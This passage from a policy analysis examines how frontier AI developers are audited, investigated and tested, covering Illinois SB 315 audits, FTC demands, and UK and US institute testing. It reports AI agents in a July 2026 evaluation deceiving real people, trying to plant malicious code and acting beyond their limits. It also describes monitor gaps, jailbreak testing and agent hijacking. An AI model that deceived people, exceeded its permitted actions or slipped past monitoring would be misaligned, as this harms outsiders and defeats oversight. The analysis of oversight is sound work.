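At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she might report that she reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The second report is much better evidence of whether the company keeps its promises, which the Illinois audit is supposed to establish.

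The wording of SB 315 suggests a level 2 audit. The report must contain a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, and Brundage and colleagues write that level 1 reveals relatively little about a company as a whole and would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. But the Act's test is only whether the developer "substantially complied", and a developer could argue that a level 1 review is best practice because the AI industry has usually gone no further. Until a court or the attorney general rejects that argument, a company can probably choose either level.

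### Two audits of the same company

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an automated monitor watches all its internal AI agents and that a person reviews every alert within 24 hours. The developer is choosing between two auditors.

Auditor A would spend three weeks reading the framework, the monitoring policy, the organisation chart and the minutes of the safety committee, and would interview the head of safety. She would find that the documents agree with one another and report that the company has substantially complied.

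In this hypothetical, Auditor B spends four months at the company with access to the monitor and its logs. He draws a random sample of 500 from the 200,000 sessions the agents ran last month and checks whether each one reached the monitor. Twelve did not, because a wrong setting had labelled them as routine software. That is 2.4% of the sample, or about 4,800 sessions a month if the sample is typical. The company corrects the setting, and B tests it again and, like the other auditor, reports substantial compliance.

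*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of information an auditor can use. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and internal tests, and technical information comes from logs, code and monitoring systems. A relied almost entirely on structural information, while B's finding required technical information. The categories apply just as well to auditors from outside the company.

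Gomez and colleagues point out that governance structures change slowly, so findings about them stay accurate for longer than findings about a model. That is an advantage of A's method, but the method would not have revealed the wrong label, because the policy was correct and the fault was in the software. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring during three weeks inside the company, so B's discovery is realistic.

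The auditor also chooses the sample size. If the monitor misses 2.4% of sessions, a random sample of ten has a 78% chance of containing none of them (0.976^10). With 100 sessions the chance falls to about 9%, and with 500 it is negligible. An auditor who looked at only ten sessions could truthfully report that she had tested the live system and found no faults.

The published summaries of A's and B's reports would give the same conclusion. B has to describe the missed sessions only if he considers them a "material" deviation, and he may decide they aren't, since the company has fixed the problem. The full reports differ mainly in their methods sections. Even there, A might make the better impression, because her report contains nothing sensitive and the company can publish it in full, whereas it would redact parts of B's account of the monitor.

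A's audit may not satisfy the Act. Section 10 requires the company to implement its framework and comply with it, but A checked only that the company had written one. The attorney general could reasonably argue that this was not an audit of compliance. To win on that argument, he would have to notice the problem in the redacted report, sue, and convince a judge of what auditing standards require, although the field has hardly any standards.

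### Predictable scope and paid auditors

Developers have good reasons to want an audit whose scope they know in advance. OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have in effect already created one. With a single list of required documents, a company can prepare them once, plan its engineers' time and expect the same treatment as its rivals. Every extra system an auditor enters is another way for secrets to leak. An auditor who bills for her time may also have a commercial reason to widen the audit.

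Critics reply that the company controls the budget, so an auditor who wants more work has to please it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who is difficult can still expect to lose next year's contract. Under SB 315, the company can change auditors without disclosing why or what it paid them.

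The problem may be worse in AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. Other fields often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below those thresholds, and Illinois sets no such limit. The auditors are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, another evaluator, 15 to 20.

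SB 315 has some safeguards against an auditor who defers too readily to the developer. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improved results in financial auditing. A signature makes it easier to blame an auditor for overlooking a fault, but only if the fault later comes to light.

Paying auditors from a common fund would address the problem more directly. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could have collected the auditors' fees the same way and let the state assign the auditors. This would give officials new discretion, which they could use to send a hostile auditor to a company they disliked. Random assignment from an approved list would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular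 model, because little evidence shows how well the alternatives work.

Developers can have the predictability they want, and audits can still be thorough, if the law sets the subjects of the audit and lets the auditor choose the samples. A company could know a year ahead that the auditor will test its monitor and how many sessions she will examine, but not which ones. It could then plan for the work but could not tidy up only the records she was going to see. The critics worry mainly that an auditor might not want to draw a sample at all, and a minimum level of assurance would address that better than a general right to materials. SB 315 doesn't expressly let officials set such a minimum, but the emergency management agency's yearly report, first due by January 2029, must recommend any changes the agency thinks the Act needs.

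## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can question a frontier AI developer without an AI-specific law. Its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices lets it demand records from almost anyone who may hold relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the FTC can go to court, which an auditor in Illinois can't do. The company can usually withhold the records until a judge has ruled on the demand. In October 2026 the FTC began using this power on OpenAI and Anthropic.

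### What the FTC has asked for

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI poses to consumers, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The official expected to send demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start of the inquiry to the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, wrote that it had been under way "for weeks", but also that it started before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would make it more than two months old. The official said the break-in had made the inquiry more urgent.

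The FTC sent its first formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

These requests fit the two kinds of conduct the FTC can punish. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. Marketing materials and privacy policies contain a developer's promises about safety, and incident records help show whether the developer kept them.

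On 26 October the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors the same day. It warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how its models are designed. OpenAI had promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC, Stanciuc reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

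By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It had not named the executives or given a date for their testimony. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name those companies. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found violations. The demands are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the FTC asked for full transcripts of the incidents or only the companies' reports on them.

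The FTC could send METR a demand without suspecting it of anything, since the FTC can question witnesses as well as suspects and METR has analysed incidents for both companies. METR generally couldn't refuse by citing a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The FTC would gain a source independent of the developer's account, but developers might become more careful about what they show evaluators.

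Both companies that received the October demands had disclosed incidents themselves. If disclosure mainly attracts investigators, other developers will have a reason not to report their own. A federal task force co-chaired by FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson tried to prevent this in October by telling all AI companies to report incidents immediately, but officials may never learn of incidents that a company leaves out.

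### How a civil investigative demand works

The October demands were civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In 2024 it used these orders to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains how 6(b) orders differ from civil investigative demands.

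| | Civil investigative demand | Section 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether particular conduct broke the law | To study a market, with no need for a law enforcement purpose |
| What the FTC can obtain | Documents, written answers, objects and testimony | Sworn written reports and answers |
| How the recipient can object | Petition to the FTC | Petition to the FTC |
| What happens after a refusal | The FTC must ask a court to order compliance | The FTC can sue, and daily penalties can build up after 30 days |

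Each civil investigative demand must be signed by a commissioner and fall under a Commission resolution authorising that kind of investigation. In November 2023 the Commission adopted a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, so one commissioner can approve a demand without a new vote. It is not known whether the October demands rely on that resolution.

The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. Under the FTC's rules, a copy of the resolution is sufficient notice of the inquiry's purpose and scope. A broad resolution can therefore leave the company with little basis for judging whether the questions fall within that scope.

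The company must meet with FTC staff within 14 days to discuss problems with the demand. It can file a petition to limit or quash the demand within 20 days of receiving it, or by the deadline for answering if that comes sooner. The Commission considers only objections that the company raised in the talks with staff. While a petition is pending, the company doesn't have to comply with the parts it disputes, and the Commission is supposed to rule within 40 days.

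If the companies received their demands on 14 October, they had to meet FTC staff by 28 October and file any petition by 3 November. A ruling on a petition filed on 3 November would be due in mid-December. No petition appears in coverage up to 4 November, but FTC staff can extend the filing deadline.

The same commissioners who authorise investigations also decide these petitions, and they rarely grant them. Only Ferguson and one other commissioner took part in the 28 October vote on a set of pricing orders, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. Ferguson had already said in September that records showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae. If a developer petitioned to have questions on that subject dropped as unnecessary, Ferguson would be considering the petition after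 taking a public position on the answer.

Talks with staff probably influence what a company hands over more than petitions do. Senior staff can narrow the questions or extend the deadline without a vote, and an investigator who wants documents soon has reason to accept a sensible compromise. Because these talks are private, a company may also persuade staff to ask for too little without outsiders finding out.

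Petitions and the Commission's rulings on them are public, apart from confidential passages. Companies often avoid filing petitions because doing so reveals the investigation. This disclosure matters less to OpenAI and Anthropic, since the FTC has already confirmed it is investigating them. A petition would normally include the demand, so it might be the public's best chance to see what the FTC asked.

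If the Commission rejects the petition, the company can still refuse to comply. The FTC must then ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. A Section 6(b) order gives less protection, because a company that waits for a court ruling and loses may owe penalties for the days it waited.

### What a judge checks

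Judges who enforce these demands still apply a test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded detailed reports on whether they were obeying. The companies refused, but the Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant". The agency doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing and can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

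In the hypothetical dispute over training transcripts, the FTC would probably win. Transcripts of a particular training run are a definite category and are relevant to how the model escaped. The developer could argue that a sample would be enough, but the test doesn't require the FTC to choose the least demanding method. The cost of producing the records wouldn't help the developer much either. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a burden is excessive only if it threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a company's normal business. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would have difficulty showing that.

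The developer's best argument might be that the FTC protects consumers, whereas the model attacked another company during an internal test. But judges usually don't decide such questions until the agency brings a case, unless the agency plainly lacks authority. The FTC could also reply that it needs the records to find out whether the developer misled its customers about safety. The argument that the law doesn't cover internal testing, which lawyers have raised against the European Commission, is therefore less useful to American developers at this stage.

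### Media Matters and the question of motive

A demand can pass the *Morton Salt* test even if officials sent it to punish someone. *Media Matters v. FTC* shows how a court can stop such a demand.

Media Matters is a left-leaning group that monitors the American media. In 2023 it reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then opened investigations of the group, and federal courts blocked both investigations because they were probably retaliation for the group's speech, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

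The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand on 20 May 2025, as part of an inquiry into whether groups had organised advertising boycotts. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court in Washington, the FTC demanded all of Media Matters' studies of social media advertising and the data and code needed to reproduce them. It also demanded the group's budgets and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

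Media Matters sued on 23 June instead of waiting for the FTC to enforce the demand, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand while the case continued. She found that the group was likely to prove that the FTC had violated the First Amendment by acting with "retaliatory animus", according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*.

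The FTC asked the appeals court to suspend her order, and in October the court refused by two votes to one. Judges normally hear a company's objections only after the agency seeks enforcement, but the majority relied on an exception for First Amendment claims, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and the FTC warned that the order could endanger government investigations more generally, according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

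Three appeal judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer at a hearing on 13 April 2026, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the agency said that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues and asked the court to dismiss its appeal. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid an adverse ruling, and has since announced on its website a "complete and total victory". The findings of August and October 2025 were preliminary, so they show only that the retaliation claim was likely to succeed.

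The FTC might have won if the judge had considered only the scope of its questions, because an advertising boycott can break competition law and a group that writes about advertisers may have relevant records. But the breadth of a demand can be evidence of motive, and an investigator of boycotts has no obvious need for the code behind a media study.

In a case like this, officials' public statements can provide much of the evidence. The ACLU of D.C., which sided with Media Matters, cites statements in which Ferguson and others called the inquiry's targets "progressives" and "leftists". An official with the same motive who said nothing in public would be much harder to stop, because courts seldom let a company search an agency's files at this stage.

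Anthropic might be able to make a similar claim. It predicted in its share filing that it would continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. According to Walker, Ferguson has also accused AI companies of spreading panic to obtain a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Companies have a constitutional right to argue for regulation, so a demand that punished them for doing so would be unlawful.

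The claim looks weak on the public evidence, though. The FTC opened the inquiry before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development in September. OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, and both companies' models had attacked outsiders. The FTC has confirmed a demand for testimony only at Anthropic, but it says people at other companies received such demands too. The claim would look stronger if those people at other companies turned out to be junior staff or witnesses against Anthropic.

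Developers also can't use this exception for ordinary complaints about cost or trade secrets. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Supreme Court unanimously recognised in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) that a subpoena can cause First Amendment harm. The foundation also argues that *Axon v. FTC* (2023) opened the courts to constitutional challenges to FTC demands. That reading is contestable, since *Axon* concerned challenges to the FTC's structure and its in-house trials. Even if it is right, a developer that objects only to the length of a 50-page list of questions must still wait for the FTC to go to court.

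### Time and continuous oversight

Media Matters was protected because it could keep its records while the courts considered the FTC's demand, though it had to pay for the lawsuit. The FTC also had a reason to explain itself, because a judge had to rule before the demand could be enforced. Court review before compliance would be even more valuable to a developer facing an unreasonable demand for its model weights, since a later ruling can't undo a leak.

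The same procedure can help a developer that has something to hide. The FTC gave up its demand to Media Matters nearly eleven months after sending it, and was never able to enforce it. Such a delay does much more damage when officials need to know whether a model now on sale is safe than when they are investigating a past incident, because the company must preserve records of the incident and investigators can still read them a year later.

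Civil investigative demands are also poorly suited to continuous oversight, because each one concerns particular conduct and can be contested by its recipient. Section 6(b) lets the FTC require "annual or special" reports, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*. The FTC could in principle require developers to report every year on their safeguards and incidents, but officials would be relying on the companies' own accounts.

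A settlement could give the FTC more access. Its data security settlements commonly last 20 years and require an outside assessment every two years. If the FTC found that an AI developer had misled the public about safety, it could seek similar terms and negotiate which systems the assessor may access. But the company usually chooses and pays the assessor, even where the FTC must approve the choice, so this approach would share some of the problems of the Illinois audits.

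### A standing power to inspect AI developers

Congress could instead let inspectors enter a developer's offices and read its records at any time, much as bank examiners have standing access to banks. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would limit that power.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city rule that let police read a hotel's guest register on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the rule, five to four, because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. A law that fined a developer for refusing an inspector, with no chance to object first, would probably have the same defect.

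Closely regulated industries are an exception, and the government can inspect them without a warrant or prior review. The Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

Frontier AI fits that description better than hotels do, given that several states have passed laws about its catastrophic risks. But courts also consider whether an industry has been regulated so closely for so long that its owners expect inspections. California's law on frontier developers took effect only in January 2026, so a court would probably not treat them as closely regulated yet. A federal licensing law might change that. Even then, under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the inspections would have to be necessary, and the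 law would have to limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search. A right to see anything at any time would be vulnerable to legal challenge whether or not the exception for closely regulated industries applied.

Complying with *Patel* wouldn't have to take months. The Court required only an opportunity for review, and it expected most hotel owners to cooperate. It suggested that an officer could issue a subpoena without evidence of a crime, and that an owner who objected could ask an administrative judge to quash it. The police could guard the register in the meantime if they suspected the owner would alter it.

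An inspector could have a copy of the training transcripts sealed on the day of the visit, and a judge could decide within a week whether the inspector may open it. Live systems are harder to inspect this way, because a developer with a week's notice can repair a faulty monitor before anyone tests it. Under *Patel*, officials who need surprise can also get a warrant from a judge without telling the company first.

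## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are government institutes that test frontier models, often before release. Neither has legal power to demand a model, so they test what developers agree to show them. Developers have sometimes given them extensive access, including to versions of models without safeguards. But when AISI reportedly lost early access to several new models in September 2026, it could only negotiate to restore that access.

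### The American agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, housed within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These would give it access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement gives no minimum time for testing and does not explain who decides whether a new model is "major".

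The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the two older ones. A month later President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to design another voluntary framework, this one for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

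| Publicly known terms | Memoranda of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any that volunteer |
| Time of access | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model |
| Versions without safeguards | Not announced | Developers "frequently" provide them | Not specified |
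| Who may test | The institute | Evaluators from across government, in classified settings if needed | Federal agencies |
| Publication of results | Not announced | Not announced | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

"Frequently" describes what developers have done, so it does not show that any of them must hand over such a version. The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the framework. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

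The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official both sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors. She suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models first. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

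TechTarget (2026) also questions how voluntary the framework is for companies that want federal contracts. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about refusing. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it declined to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The dispute showed how much pressure the government can put on a developer without a law on access, though it wasn't about testing.

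CAISI is weak. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. (By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Critics fear officials could tone down findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

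Secrecy might help CAISI obtain access, since a developer risks less by showing a model to testers who won't publish their findings. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the testers asked for enough access.

### What developers have given

The most detailed public account of access comes from a developer. In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received:

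- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests that the public version would refuse
- OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests
- tests with some safeguards, and the system that bans accounts, switched off

AISI's testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Their access was unusually deep, but the list of what they could access doesn't include training data or transcripts of training, so the same access would not have given the hypothetical regulator the records it wants.

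Other developers have disclosed less. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked developers about the terms they gave outside evaluators, both private and government. The answers are the developers' own claims.

| | OpenAI | Zhipu (China) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Yes, by named organisations | Planned, with organisations it would not name | None |
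| Longest period of access | More than two weeks | More than three weeks | – |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only model without filters | Model without filters | – |
| Number of queries | Above the public limit, but capped | Unlimited | – |
| Publication | Free for tests of the released model, with approval for earlier tests | Several arrangements, some with company review | – |

OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that its contracts with private assessors require its approval before the assessors publish. No comparable text of a government agreement is public, so AISI may have better terms.

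Access also varies between models from the same developer. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful" of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it.

These differences make test results hard to compare. For example, AISI measures how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. That figure measures improvement in the safeguards only if the testers had similar access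 each time.

Suppose two developers have equally good safeguards. One lets AISI read its monitor's reasoning and switches off account bans, and the testers find a jailbreak in three hours. The other gives them ordinary accounts and keeps banning those accounts, so they need twelve hours. The second model appears four times as hard to break, although the difference comes entirely from the testers' access. A developer that cares about its reputation would then have a reason to restrict that access.

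OpenAI makes the related point that AISI could find some failures that would be much harder for an attacker without its access to find. AISI could address both problems by running the same basic tests under identical conditions for every developer and separately reporting results from tests that used deeper access, but only if every developer agrees to those basic conditions.

### AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026

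Deep access can also endanger people who had no part in negotiating it. In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models by having them act as agents and try to break into two simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), both choices were common practice in testing what frontier models can do.

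In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including attempts to deceive real people and to get malicious code into public software. In the most serious case, a human reviewer noticed the code and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it wrote that several attempts came close to succeeding.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models, because most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. Some later agents also found and used accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

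The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

The agents' instructions were part of the problem. According to OpenAI (2026), they named some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. That doesn't fully explain the incident, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

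AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published new testing terms, so the only conditions known to have become stricter are the ones AISI set for itself. On 4 August OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test and how quickly testers report incidents. OpenAI had good reason to include reporting, because AISI told it about the incident only on 3 August, six days after discovering it. Anthropic thanked AISI and called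 for a broader conversation about safe testing, in a statement quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still working out the review's scope when AISI published its report. AISI therefore had to decide how much of its own work an outsider could see, as developers do when AISI tests their models.

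### When a restriction is about security

After July, a developer could reasonably insist that AISI isolate its tests from the internet. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, but AISI could copy the tools an agent needs onto the test network. Insisting that the developer's classifiers stay on would reduce the same danger, but it would limit the testers much more, because AISI could no longer find out what the model can do for someone who gets around them.

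Other conditions would do little or nothing for security. A developer's right to approve AISI's publications would not have stopped any agent in July. A right to watch the tests live might have, but the developer would also see the questions. AISI could instead monitor the tests itself and alert the developer when an agent exceeds its permitted limits.

If OpenAI or Anthropic called a test too dangerous for AISI but kept running it in-house with similar controls, security would also be a weak explanation for the refusal. In-house tests can be dangerous too, since both companies' models had attacked outsiders during them.

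Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. The company released the model to approved partners on 1 September, four weeks after the report on the July incident, and for the first time left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The timing suggests a connection with the incident, but Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model, which makes it less likely that the company was singling out AISI.

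On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which is consistent with that policy only if American authorities had tested it first.

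The White House might want to learn about a dangerous capability before foreign governments do, which would be a kind of security reason for the request. But the request reportedly depended on where the testers were, so AISI couldn't have satisfied it by improving its controls. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro.

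AISI could not appeal because it had no legal right to the models, and the American order on frontier AI expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the US government. The companies had no formal order to contest, since the White House had reportedly only made a request. British ministers negotiated instead. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the talks ran from a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations in New York.

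On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, and it is unclear whether AISI's new security controls helped.

A developer cannot appeal if an institute declines to test its model or tests it badly, but it can withhold its next model from the institute. An institute that gets too little access can refuse to test or complain publicly, but either response may reduce its access further.

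### Trust, speed and a right of access

The institutes and developers argue that voluntary testing is faster and goes deeper than compulsory testing would. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week during the 2025 tests, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems in response to the testers' findings. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and a formal demand might have taken longer than that to draft.

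OpenAI has an interest in praising arrangements it can leave, but it did fix the flaws, and AISI also thought the safeguards had become much stronger. In both cases, however, OpenAI wanted to find the flaws, so these cases are weaker evidence of how a developer would behave if a test might delay a profitable release.

The events of September are the best argument for a statutory right of access. A law could set a minimum for every developer, covering which models the institute can access, for how long and with which safeguards turned off, and what it may publish. Developers could still volunteer more, so the weekly meetings could continue. The European Union can already compel access, though there is no public record that it has done so.

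A British law would have limited effect because the major developers are foreign. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could keep its model out of the country, and the US government could forbid the company to comply. An American law would be much more effective, since most of the companies are in the United States. Narayan acknowledged Britain's dependence in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

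Neither government has proposed such a right. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the British government is considering rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

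In the United States, the June order rules out using the framework to require licences or approval for new models, and the White House accord that developers signed in September is voluntary too. Some members of Congress have drafted bills to give CAISI permanent legal standing, but none had passed when the new agreements were announced in May. Permanent standing would protect the centre from being abolished by a later administration, but developers could still refuse to provide models unless Congress also required them to.

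Without a legal minimum for access, legislators are among the few people who can ask whether an institute has accepted too little. In Britain, even this scrutiny has been slow. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked AISI for a meeting in July, and AISI did not confirm the request until September.

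## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, whereas government institutes mostly test models over a connection that the developer provides. No law requires frontier AI developers to host embedded evaluators, so their access depends on a contract with the company they are examining. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such evaluators, and OpenAI's head promised them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's November agreements give less access than that, but they let outsiders study models during training.

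### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It was a pilot on a narrow subject, so it could not establish whether Anthropic's safety practices worked as a whole.

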